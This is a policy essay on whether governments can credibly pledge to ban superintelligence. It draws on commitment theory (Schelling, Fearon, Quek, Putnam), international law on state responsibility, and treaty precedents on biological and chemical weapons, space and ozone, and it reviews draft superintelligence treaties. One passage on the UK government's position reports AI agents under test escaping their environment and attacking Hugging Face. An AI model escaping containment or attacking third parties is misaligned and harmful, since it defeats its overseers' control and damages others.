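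Trump and Xi apparently went further when they met in China in November. According to VOA, Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement. The public therefore has only one participant's summary, and outsiders will be unable to check what was promised if the two governments later disagree.

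Even in writing, the promise would be narrow. It covers how the two countries' armed forces use AI and would not restrict what private companies build. The word "involved" is also vague. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, supports the understanding but warned that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each recommendation is involved in the decision but has little time to assess it.

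### London

Britain has the most organised parliamentary campaign. By late July, more than 125 UK lawmakers, a little under a tenth of the two Houses of Parliament, supported ControlAI, the group that Andrea Miotti runs (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). They backed formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, which is a much weaker measure than a ban. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords and former Labour MP who leads the effort, also wants serious investment in British AI because the country is "completely reliant" on American and Chinese models. A minister could grant much of what she asks for without restricting any company.

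On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to request an outright ban. They asked him to support a bill against superintelligence by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 next year to pursue an international agreement. The signatories range from Labour's John McDonnell to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, and include 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter has fewer names than the earlier campaign, perhaps because some lawmakers accept that superintelligence is a threat but do not want to ban it, or because the organisers had less time, since Sobel had introduced his bill only three days before.

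The letter was an attempt to change Burnham's mind, because the government had already refused to back a ban. On 8 September, the day Sobel presented the bill, it said that a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

There is a reasonable case for the government's preference. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were not superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence would not have stopped them, but a rule on how companies secure their tests might have. However, narrower measures would not establish when a company should stop making its models more capable, which is what Sobel's supporters want to know. The two approaches are compatible, and the government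 has not publicly explained why Britain could not have both.

### Who asks and who refuses

Most of those calling for a ban do not run governments. On 22 November, the day Wang published his essay, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wrote that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton's warnings as a reason for concern. In September, Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for "another warning shot". The British letter came from backbenchers, peers and former ministers. The refusals come from Trump and Burnham's government, who would have to enforce a ban and answer for its costs.

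The presidents and prime ministers who signed the September call also acknowledged the danger, writing of "serious risks to safety and security". Legislators do not agree among themselves, since more than nine in ten members of the British Parliament did not sign the letter to Burnham. Signing such a letter is easy for an MP, because somebody else would have to decide which research is illegal and what to do when a company moves abroad. The 15 former ministers who signed know what that job involves, though they signed only after leaving it.

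The governments all expect large benefits from AI. The leaders who signed the September call opened with AI's potential to improve lives and advance science, and they also worried that controls might widen the gap between countries with and without access to the technology. Trump thinks existing law can deal with the risks, and he objects on principle to international bodies making rules for Americans. The British government prefers to act on specific security threats.

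These are mostly reasons for caution about regulating today's AI. They are weaker against a conditional ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, because most of the hoped-for benefits might come from far less capable systems. A government could accept all these reasons and still promise to ban superintelligence. The exception is the fear of losing a race, which does apply to superintelligence and probably matters most in Washington.

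Some of the people asking for guardrails will gain power in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. They could then send Trump a bill. He could veto it, but he would then have to say which guardrails he opposes.

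## When a state's promise is believable

If a government promised that nobody would build superintelligence, its citizens, its foreign rivals and the companies would each have to decide whether to believe it. Political scientists call a commitment credible when others have reason to expect the government to keep it, because breaking it would be difficult or would harm the government. Solemn wording adds little, since a government that plans to do nothing can use the same words as one that plans to act.

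In a national pledge, a government promises the public and other states that there will be no superintelligence, and threatens to stop any company that tries to build it. If the companies do not believe the threat, the government will probably fail to keep the promise.

### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory in the 1950s. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that a negotiator can gain power by giving up freedom of choice. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but announces that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe this, knowing how much the buyer values the house. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. His announcement is now true, and he can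 prove it by showing the seller the contract.

The buyer's bet works only if the third party insists on collecting. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer that person a modest sum to release the buyer. A pledge not to build superintelligence would have the same weakness if a ministry were responsible for enforcing it, because the prime minister could ask the minister to release the government from it. A court or an independent regulator would be harder to persuade.

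Legislation can also bind a government, whereas a president who has only given his word can quickly change his mind. Schelling observed that American negotiators have a firm position when their limits are set by law and everyone can see that Congress will not meet in time to change them.

Threats need more care than promises about prices. Once somebody has done the forbidden thing, punishing them no longer prevents it, and both sides may prefer to let it drop. Schelling therefore warned that any visible loophole makes a threat less credible beforehand. If a company finished a superintelligence that was earning billions and designing new drugs, a government that had vowed to punish the company would have good reasons to look for an excuse not to, and a vague definition of superintelligence would provide one.

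Schelling's remedy was to penalize visible acts that come before the harm, such as carrying a weapon. A man who wants to kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it, even though the steps themselves hurt nobody. A company's steps towards superintelligence might be a training run above a compute threshold, or handing most of its research to its own models. Inspectors could check for either long before anyone had to decide whether a system was superintelligent. Early penalties matter even more here than in Schelling's example, because a government might be unable to undo the last step.

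Schelling also noted that corporations have a "right to be sued". This right helps them borrow, because lenders can take them to court if they don't pay. A government could likewise make its promise more believable by letting citizens sue it for failing to enforce a ban, though it would lose some freedom.

### Audience costs and their critics

Politics can bind a government even without a court. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between two states as a war of attrition, in which either side can escalate, give in or attack at any point. A leader who gives in incurs an audience cost, the political damage from being seen to break their word, which grows as the public confrontation continues. Each side therefore learns how serious the other is by watching how long it persists. The model also implies that democratic leaders,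 who have stronger audiences at home, are less likely to back down.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can show intent. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which they incur only if they fail to follow through, or they can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. These results depend on the signal being costly, so they give no reason to believe a statement in a speech that nobody will remember.

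Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, added two more kinds of cost. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorted them by when the government pays and whether the final bill depends on what it does later. His examples come from war and diplomacy, but all four have counterparts in a pledge on superintelligence:

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Does the bill depend on keeping its word? | Possible example for superintelligence |
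|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Paying a company to cancel a planned training run |
| Installment | Later, in stages | No | Signing a long contract for monitoring data centres |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the government recovers some of it by keeping its word | Training inspectors, which makes later enforcement cheaper |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the government pays only if it breaks its word | Staking a prime minister's reputation on a public vow |

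In December 2017 Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Everyone read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Sending the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and participants judged how likely X was to carry it out. With sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, they found a low-cost threat no more credible than one with no cost, and only the highest cost made a clear difference. Reducible costs made the threat more credible even when they were low.

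The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over from people judging an imaginary border dispute to AI executives judging a regulator. But the pattern still suggests that a government willing to make only a small sacrifice might gain more from hiring inspectors in advance than from a vow it would be slightly embarrassed to break.

Historians have found audience costs hard to see in real crises. Marc Trachtenberg, whom Quek quotes, studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject, argues that leaders generally avoid following Schelling's advice to tie their own hands. Some of the effect may be invisible, because a leader who fears being punished politically for backing down will not make the threat. That would also explain why governments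 prefer vague statements on superintelligence.

A pledge about AI would probably create weaker audience costs than a military threat. Schelling pointed out that staking one's reputation works only if people can see both the promise and the outcome. A training run is harder to notice than troops crossing a border, because it looks like any other activity in a data centre. Voters who did notice a broken pledge might care more about jobs or losing to a foreign rival than about consistency. Quek notes recent research suggesting that audience costs exist in authoritarian states too. China's leaders might therefore also suffer politically for breaking a promise, though foreigners would struggle to tell how much.

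The other side can also make it easier for a state to back down. Quek's *Untying Hands* (2021) identifies three ways one state can do this for another: counterthreats, reassurance, and presenting a retreat as the right thing to do. In his experiments, these strategies reduced public disapproval of a retreat. A company could try all three on a government by threatening to move abroad, promising that its own limits will keep the system safe, and describing continued development as a patriotic duty.

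### Leaders who cannot deliver

A leader who dreads breaking a promise may still break it. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international bargaining as a game on two boards. A leader faces foreign governments on one, and parties, agencies and interest groups at home on the other. An agreement survives only if it falls within the leader's "win-set", the set of agreements that enough people at home would accept.

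Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, where a government chooses to cheat, from involuntary defection, where it cannot get its promise approved at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress never approved the change. Audience costs cannot solve this problem, because a president may lack the votes to keep a promise however much he would suffer for breaking it.

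A president who pledged today that nobody in the United States would build superintelligence would face the same difficulty. From January 2027, a new statute would need either the approval of both a Democratic Congress and Donald Trump, or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override his veto. The AI companies also take part in the domestic bargaining.

### Two conditions for keeping the pledge

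These ideas fit into two simple conditions, one for the company and one for the government.

- **The company complies if p × L ≥ G.** Here p is the chance of punishment, L is what the company loses if punished, and G is what it gains from continuing.
- **The government enforces if A + S ≥ C.** Here A is the cost of breaking its word, S is the benefit of stopping the company, and C is the cost of stopping it.

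Both conditions must hold, and they are connected because p depends partly on whether the company expects the government to enforce its pledge. Suppose a company expects to gain $30 billion by continuing and to lose $50 billion if punished. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that inspectors would notice and a 70% chance that the government would then act, multiplying the two gives p = 56%. The expected loss is $28 billion, so the company continues. If better inspection raised the chance of detection to 95%, p would be about 67%, the expected loss would be about $33 billion, and the company would stop.

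These figures are invented, and the real G could be much larger. If a company valued superintelligence at $1 trillion and put p at 50%, it would take a potential loss of $2 trillion to deter it. That is two and a half times Anthropic's reported valuation, and a company cannot lose more than it has, so a fine would not be enough. The government could instead threaten executives with prison, or it could reduce G by having inspectors switch off a training run before the company gains much from it.

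G also depends on rivals. A company that stops alone loses ground to every competitor, but if a national law stops them all, it loses ground only to foreign ones. This may be why some executives who refuse to slow down alone say they would accept common rules.

Suppose a government would gain 40 points from stopping a company (S) and lose 60 (C). It will enforce its pledge only if it would lose at least 20 points by breaking it. If C were 45, a small embarrassment would be enough, but if C were 200, no plausible embarrassment would be. The pledge therefore changes the government's decision only when S is modestly smaller than C. Pledges are easiest to make while superintelligence is a distant prospect and C is low, but C rises as a company gets close and more investment, jobs and national prestige depend on it.

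A pledge alone raises only A. It does not give inspectors the right to enter data centres or courts the power to impose penalties, so p and L stay where existing law left them. A statute can raise p and L. It would usually raise A too, since a state looks worse ignoring its own law than ignoring a speech, and it may lower C because officials would not have to improvise their powers during a crisis.

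### What an observer should infer

Outsiders cannot see A, S or C, but they can see what a government does and consider which other governments would have done the same. Suppose that 20 of 100 governments sincerely intend to stop superintelligence and 80 do not. Sincere governments issue a public statement 90% of the time and insincere ones 60% of the time, since a statement is easy to make and popular. Half of the sincere governments also pass a statute, but only 5% of the insincere ones do. These numbers are illustrative.

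| What the observer sees | Sincere governments (of 20) | Insincere governments (of 80) | Chance that this one is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| No statement | 2 | 32 | 6% |
| A statute | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| No statute | 10 | 76 | 12% |

The observer started with a 20% estimate that a government was sincere. A statement raises that estimate to 27%, because 18 of the 66 governments that make one are sincere. A statute raises it to 71%, because 10 of the 14 governments that pass one are sincere. The statute raises it more because insincere governments sign statements freely but rarely pass laws that would work against their interests.

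A government's refusal to make even an easy statement is also evidence. With these numbers, it lowers the observer's confidence in the government from 20% to 6%, a larger change than the statement would have produced. But the refusal might just be honest caution about a promise the government cannot yet keep, in which case the 90% is too high and confidence should fall less.

The calculation covers only what a statute reveals about a government. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010), a draft paper on why states join such bodies, distinguishes signals, which reveal what a government already wants, from commitments, which change what it does later. A statute can be both. Even if an insincere government passed one to win votes, prosecutors, judges or a future opposition might still use it.

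### The case for a pledge without a law

Many supporters of a pledge would accept all this and still want one now, because laws are slow. Some theory supports them. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) showed that even a costless threat can convey information. States know that threats can be dangerous because they change how others see them, so they make them only when sufficiently resolved. A pledge on superintelligence might likewise frighten off investors, which would discourage governments that did not mean it from making one. If only 30% of insincere governments made the pledge, rather than 60%, the pledge would raise the observer's estimate that a government was sincere from 20% to 43%.

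The best historical support comes from Putnam's main example, the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1% of national output, Japan to new efforts to reach 7% growth, and Jimmy Carter to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted, so he could have kept the benefits and done nothing. Instead he decided in April 1979 to lift the controls gradually, which brought American prices up to world levels by October 1981. That was late, but it was essentially what he had promised. Putnam's explanation is that breaking the promise would have been damaging at home and abroad, and that a powerful minority in each government had wanted the policy all along and could use the summit to argue for it.

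A pledge on superintelligence could help officials who want a ban in the same way. But Carter made his promise in exchange for other promises, and his partners were watching for the result. A government that makes a national pledge may have nobody waiting for it to deliver. Carter also had the legal power to decontrol oil prices administratively after Congress had blocked the change. A president without similar power over private training runs could want to keep the pledge just as much but be unable to.

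Supporters also hope that a pledge would become a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Schelling (1980), in a new edition of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, reports asking people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate. Most picked Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. "No superintelligence" could work like this for governments because it is simpler than a limit set as a number of computing operations. But a focal point only helps people who want to end up in the same place. A few early pledges might be enough to prompt many more if each government would stop provided the others did, but a widely recognised slogan will not restrain governments that would each rather race ahead while the others stopped.

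In an influential 2000 article on hard and soft law, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal defended non-binding commitments, arguing that soft law is quicker to agree on, requires states to give up less sovereignty and suits problems that nobody yet understands well. These advantages all apply to superintelligence. They also treated hardness as a matter of degree, which depends on how binding and precise a commitment is and how much authority it gives an independent body. A government could therefore make a non-binding pledge that still named a measurable limit and let an outside body report on it. Such a pledge would raise A more than a general statement would, because journalists could check it.

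Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that states keep most of their international obligations most of the time, and that breaches usually come from unclear wording, limited capacity or the time it takes to make changes. If they are right, an observer should not assume that governments will cheat. But a government without legal power over the companies lacks the kind of capacity they meant, so their argument is also a reason to pass a law granting that power.

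The strongest argument for a soft pledge is that it could be a first step. Schelling imagined two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did, but who fear being cheated. If they split the sum into many small gifts, each can test the other while risking little, and stop at the first missed payment. Governments could similarly begin by disclosing large training runs, then admit each other's inspectors, before forbidding anything.

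A pledge can also end the process, if ministers use it to show that they have already acted. A timetable would help tell these cases apart. If a government pledges to introduce a bill within a year, anyone can check a year later whether it has, but a promise to "work towards" safe AI sets no deadline to check. Norms might also affect companies directly, for example if engineers refused to work on something their government had condemned. That would raise L slightly without any law, though a company that paid enough could probably replace those engineers.

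### Laws that governments repeal or ignore

Statutes, like soft pledges, can be abandoned. In Britain no parliament can bind its successors, so a government with a solid majority could repeal a ban in months. Repeal is harder in the United States, where it normally needs both chambers of Congress and the president. In either country, however, repeal would involve a public debate and recorded votes, which would warn other states, whereas a government can abandon a bare pledge by no longer mentioning it.

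Non-enforcement is the bigger danger, because it requires no vote. In April 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user for app stores that kept offering it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended the order repeatedly. Apple and Google had removed the app from their American stores, but they restored it within a month. The penalty had not changed, but the companies had evidently decided that the chance of paying it was close to zero.

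An observer should therefore ask how easily an insincere government could have passed the statute. If the text has a loose definition, no inspectors and a minister who may grant exemptions, insincere governments might pass it 25% of the time instead of 5%. Then 20 of them would pass it alongside the 10 sincere ones, and the observer would estimate a 33% chance that a government that passed it was sincere, not much higher than for a statement.

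Legislators can make non-enforcement harder by giving an independent regulator its own budget, penalising preparatory steps that are easy to prove, and letting people outside government bring cases. American courts rarely order the executive to prosecute anybody, so the right to sue would be more useful against the companies than against the government. It would let a state attorney general or an injured competitor act when the Justice Department chose not to, unless Congress had removed that power in the same statute.

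## How earlier treaties dealt with private companies

Governments have promised before to prevent things that private companies were free to do. In one case American regulators brought the companies under control within a year, but in two others Congress took nearly two decades to pass the main law. International law did little to speed up these responses, because it holds states responsible for what their companies do less often than most people expect.

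### Who answers for a company's conduct

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, finished a set of articles on when a state is responsible for breaking international law. They are not a treaty, and the General Assembly merely took note of them on 12 December 2001, but courts often treat them as a statement of existing law. Private conduct does not normally count as an act of the state. Article 8 makes an exception when people act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and Article 11 does the same when the state "acknowledges and adopts" their conduct as its own.

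A state must closely control a private group for the group's acts to count as the state's own. The United States funded the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped plan their operations, but in 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that the contras' general dependence on this support did not make everything they did an American act. The US government buys AI services from frontier companies and encourages them to build data centres. Neither would make a company's training run an act of the United States, but a presidential order to build a superintelligence would.

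A state must also do more than praise a private act to adopt it as its own. Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The ICJ ruled the following May that the seizure was not at first Iran's act, though Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and decided to prolong it.

Iran's failure to protect the embassy was itself a breach. Varga (2020) explains in *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government* that in such cases the state is responsible for its own failure to prevent or redress the private conduct, not for the conduct itself. This standard, called due diligence, requires a state to take reasonable steps against harm by people under its control.

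The classic case is Corfu Channel. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Although nobody proved who had laid the mines, the ICJ held Albania responsible in April 1949 because it must have known about them and had given no warning. The Court held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The goals that frontier AI companies publish could serve as evidence that their host states have such knowledge.

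Pulp Mills, decided by the International Court of Justice on 20 April 2010, concerned two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina, one for the Spanish company ENCE in October 2003 and one for the Finnish company Botnia in February 2005. Under a 1975 treaty, Uruguay should have informed a joint river commission first. Uruguay argued that the commission had heard about the mills from the companies, but the Court held that information from the companies could not replace a report from the state. A government with a similar duty to report large training runs could not rely on a company's blog post to meet it.

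The Court also held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities in its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. This includes enforcing its rules against private operators. According to the ICJ's press release on the judgment, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Uruguay had broken its duties to cooperate but not its duties to protect the environment. Botnia's mill, which had opened in November 2007, kept running.

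In a non-binding advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the ICJ applied the same reasoning to greenhouse gases. A state may be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction, according to ELAW's legal digest *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* adds that the Court found a similar duty in the Paris Agreement.

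If a company built a superintelligence that harmed people abroad, other states could make the same argument against the government that had let it. They would struggle to make it beforehand, because due diligence requires reasonable effort and governments disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous. Under Article 14 of the 2001 Articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, so a government that promised to prevent superintelligence and then did nothing would not be in breach until somebody built one.

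Other states would also need a court with jurisdiction. The United States gave notice in October 1985 that it was ending its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, and China has no such acceptance in force.

### When a one-sided promise binds

A government can also take on a legal duty by announcing it. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and his ministers said publicly that the tests would end after that year's series. On 20 December 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled, by nine votes to six, that these statements bound France. The Court required no signed agreement or concession in return, because France had made the statements in public and, in the Court's view, intended to be bound.

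The Court added that it would read such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom. France moved its tests underground, and when President Jacques Chirac announced a new series in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. The Court refused because its judgment had concerned only tests in the atmosphere. A pledge not to "train" a superintelligence might similarly fail to cover a company that created one by combining or improving models it already had.

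Casual remarks don't legally bind a state. In 1986 a chamber of the International Court of Justice declined to hold Mali to a remark its president had made to journalists about a border dispute. Under guiding principles that the International Law Commission adopted in 2006, a declaration is binding only if its terms are clear and specific, and a state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily, particularly where others have relied on it.

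If a president told the UN that nobody in the United States would build superintelligence before a stated condition was met, that could create a real obligation to other states. Few governments would do this by accident, because wording such as "we aim to" or "we believe that" probably avoids the obligation.

A binding declaration by the United States would give other governments grounds to complain if it were broken, but it would not restrict companies such as OpenAI until a law passed. When French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing promised to end atmospheric nuclear tests, he was promising to stop his own armed forces, which took his orders. In the United States, even a ratified treaty is not always domestic law, and the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a president cannot make it so without Congress.

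### Four promises and the laws behind them

The next table shows how long the United States took to bring the relevant private activity under a specific rule after each of four international agreements opened for signature.

| Subject | Opened for signature | Main US rule for private actors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 10 April 1972 | Criminal statute, 22 May 1990 | 18 years |
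| Chemical weapons | 13 January 1993 | Implementing statute, 21 October 1998 | 5 years 9 months |
| Outer space | 27 January 1967 | Launch licensing statute, 30 October 1984 | 17 years 9 months |
| Ozone layer | 16 September 1987 | Agency regulation, 12 August 1988 | 11 months |

#### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The pledge bound a government agency, the army, which owned the weapons. The president could order the army to destroy them, and it did so in the early 1970s. Nixon asked for no Soviet promise in exchange. His decision helped the negotiations that produced the Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 26 March 1975.

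Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each state to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons in its territory, whoever the developer is, but does not specify criminal penalties. Britain passed its Biological Weapons Act in February 1974, before ratifying the convention, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. President George H. W. Bush signed the US equivalent, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, in May 1990.

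In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Federal prosecutors charged the ringleaders under a law against tampering with consumer products, but that law would not have covered a company that developed and kept a germ weapon without using it.

The slow legislation under the Biological Weapons Convention probably did little damage, because drug companies had no market for germ weapons. The worst violator was a state, the Soviet Union, which ran much of a vast secret programme through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The convention provided no inspectors who might have found the programme. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections, partly to protect the business secrets of its biotechnology and drug companies. AI companies could raise the same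 objection with more at stake, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model.

#### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997, explicitly covers private companies. Article VII requires each state to pass criminal laws that forbid people and companies in its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do. Governments must also declare civilian plants that handle listed chemicals, and inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague may visit them.

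The Chemical Weapons Convention had to cover chemicals that also have civilian uses, a problem much like the one with AI. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers use it today to make plastics. The convention therefore bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes and sets quantity thresholds for listed chemicals. A government must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year, and inspectors can visit a site that makes more than 200. A plant that exceeds these amounts is not necessarily making weapons, but the thresholds help inspectors decide where to look. A compute threshold could help inspectors of AI companies in the same way.

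Chemical companies helped to write the Chemical Weapons Convention. They met diplomats at a conference in Canberra in September 1989, opened plants for trial inspections and pressed for the protection of trade secrets. The companies gave up little, because governments had wanted the nerve agents and their ordinary customers had not. They also stood to lose sales if their countries stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-members. The US industry's association estimated the possible loss at about $600 million in sales a year and lobbied the Senate, which approved the convention in April 1997.

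Even with the industry in favour, Congress took another 18 months to pass the implementing law, and inspectors did not reach commercial American plants until 2000. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A president would be very tempted to use such an exception to keep inspectors out of a frontier AI laboratory.

#### Outer space

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space. The United States wanted to allow companies too, and in July 1962 NASA launched Telstar, a communications satellite owned by AT&T. The two countries' compromise became Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 10 October 1967. The article allows companies to operate in space, but states bear international responsibility for the companies' activities, and the appropriate state must authorise and continually supervise them.

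The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes well beyond the general rule on state responsibility for companies. A state is responsible for a company's activity in space even if it gave no orders, and it cannot excuse itself by showing that it took reasonable care. A 1972 convention makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground regardless of fault, and since 1988 US law has required launch companies to insure against part of that cost.

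The treaty did not itself create a licensing office. When a Texas company launched a privately funded rocket in September 1982, it had to seek approval from several agencies, none of which was in charge of private launches. In 1984, Congress put the Department of Transportation in charge of them. The delay did no harm because almost no companies had needed a license before then.

An AI version of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would make the United States responsible for whatever OpenAI or Meta built, and would require it to authorise their largest projects. This would not be a prohibition, since a government could authorise every project, but having to pay for any damage would give it a reason to examine them closely.

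#### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The promise was conditional, like the proposed pledges on superintelligence. DuPont itself judged whether the condition had been met, and for more than a decade it decided that it had not.

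In September 1986, the year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont said it would support international limits on CFCs. Its motives are still in dispute. The scientific evidence had become stronger, and the US government might otherwise have imposed rules on American companies alone. DuPont also led in research on substitutes, which would sell only if the cheaper CFCs left the market.

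Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and agreed to halve the use of CFCs by 1998. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman still told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported measured ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production.

That August the Environmental Protection Agency gave each manufacturer a production allowance. It could act so quickly because Congress had authorized it in 1977 to regulate substances that might harm the ozone layer. Governments later tightened the protocol to a full phase-out, and rich countries ended almost all production by 1996. That was more than 21 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, but only eight after the treaty.

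### What carries over to superintelligence

How quickly governments enforced a treaty depended largely on whether an agency already had the power to act. This matters for AI because OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, 15 months from now. If the United States signed an agreement on superintelligence this month and took as long to pass a law as it did after signing the chemical weapons treaty, the law would pass in September 2032. A government that expects to make a pledge later would do well to pass the enabling law first, as Congress did with ozone.

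Restrictions on trade with countries outside the agreement should also work for AI. They gave chemical companies a reason to want their own governments to take part, and limiting access to AI chips to participating countries could give AI companies the same reason.

AI companies have more at stake than DuPont did. CFCs brought DuPont about $600 million in 1987, roughly 2% of its revenue, and it was developing replacements. Safe Superintelligence Inc. has no product other than the superintelligence it is trying to build. The larger AI companies could keep selling today's models and specialised tools as a partial substitute, but their investors have paid for the expectation of something much more powerful. No earlier agreement called for an industry to give up what its investors were mainly paying for.

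An AI capability is also harder to define than a chemical. A laboratory can identify phosgene whoever made it, and the amount needed to poison a trench is roughly fixed. But AI researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, so a limit set in computing operations weakens every year unless someone lowers it.

DuPont gave in after scientists had measured damage that was already happening, and the ozone layer can slowly recover. People who fear superintelligence doubt there would be time to act after measuring its harm. If they are right, governments would have to restrain the companies based on a forecast. In the 1970s, forecasts of harm from CFCs led only to bans on most CFC spray cans in a few countries.

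### Draft treaties on superintelligence

Campaigners and researchers have already drafted agreements that generally follow these precedents by placing the duties on states, which must then control their companies.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each state would agree to prohibit "civilian or military" development of dangerous AI, which clearly includes development by companies. But the proposal defines dangerous AI loosely. The term covers human-level AI and superintelligence, but also any system that poses severe global or national security risks, so a government could argue for including or excluding almost any model.

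The agreement by Scher and colleagues covers companies in far more detail. Article I requires each state to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence throughout its jurisdiction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book, uses "shall prohibit and prevent", the usual treaty language for a duty. By contrast, the nuclear treaty mainly forbids states from helping others acquire weapons.

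Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A company could easily deny that its model met that description, so they add a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The government would not have to prove what the company intended or what its model could do.

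Under the proposed limits, states could not let anyone use more than 10^24 operations to train a new model, slightly less than DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024. The researchers would rather limit capabilities directly, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Any training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, so a Chinese official could stop an American company's training run in its own data centre. It is hard to imagine Trump agreeing to that.

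Companies would keep their data centres and could still run existing models under supervision, but any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues point out that some private businesses in America are already under permanent inspection. Nuclear power stations each have two resident federal inspectors, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without inspectors present.

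Article IX requires each state to create or empower an agency that can penalise forbidden research, and to pass the laws that agency needs. The article would cover individuals as well as companies, through interviews with researchers and checks on where they work. It sets no deadline for the laws, although states would have only 120 days to move their chips into monitored facilities. The cited precedents for binding private industry are the US chemical weapons law of 1998 and the Clean Air Act amendments that followed the Montreal Protocol, and both passed well over a year after ratification. If Congress took that long again, a company could refuse to move its chips while the penalty was still being debated.

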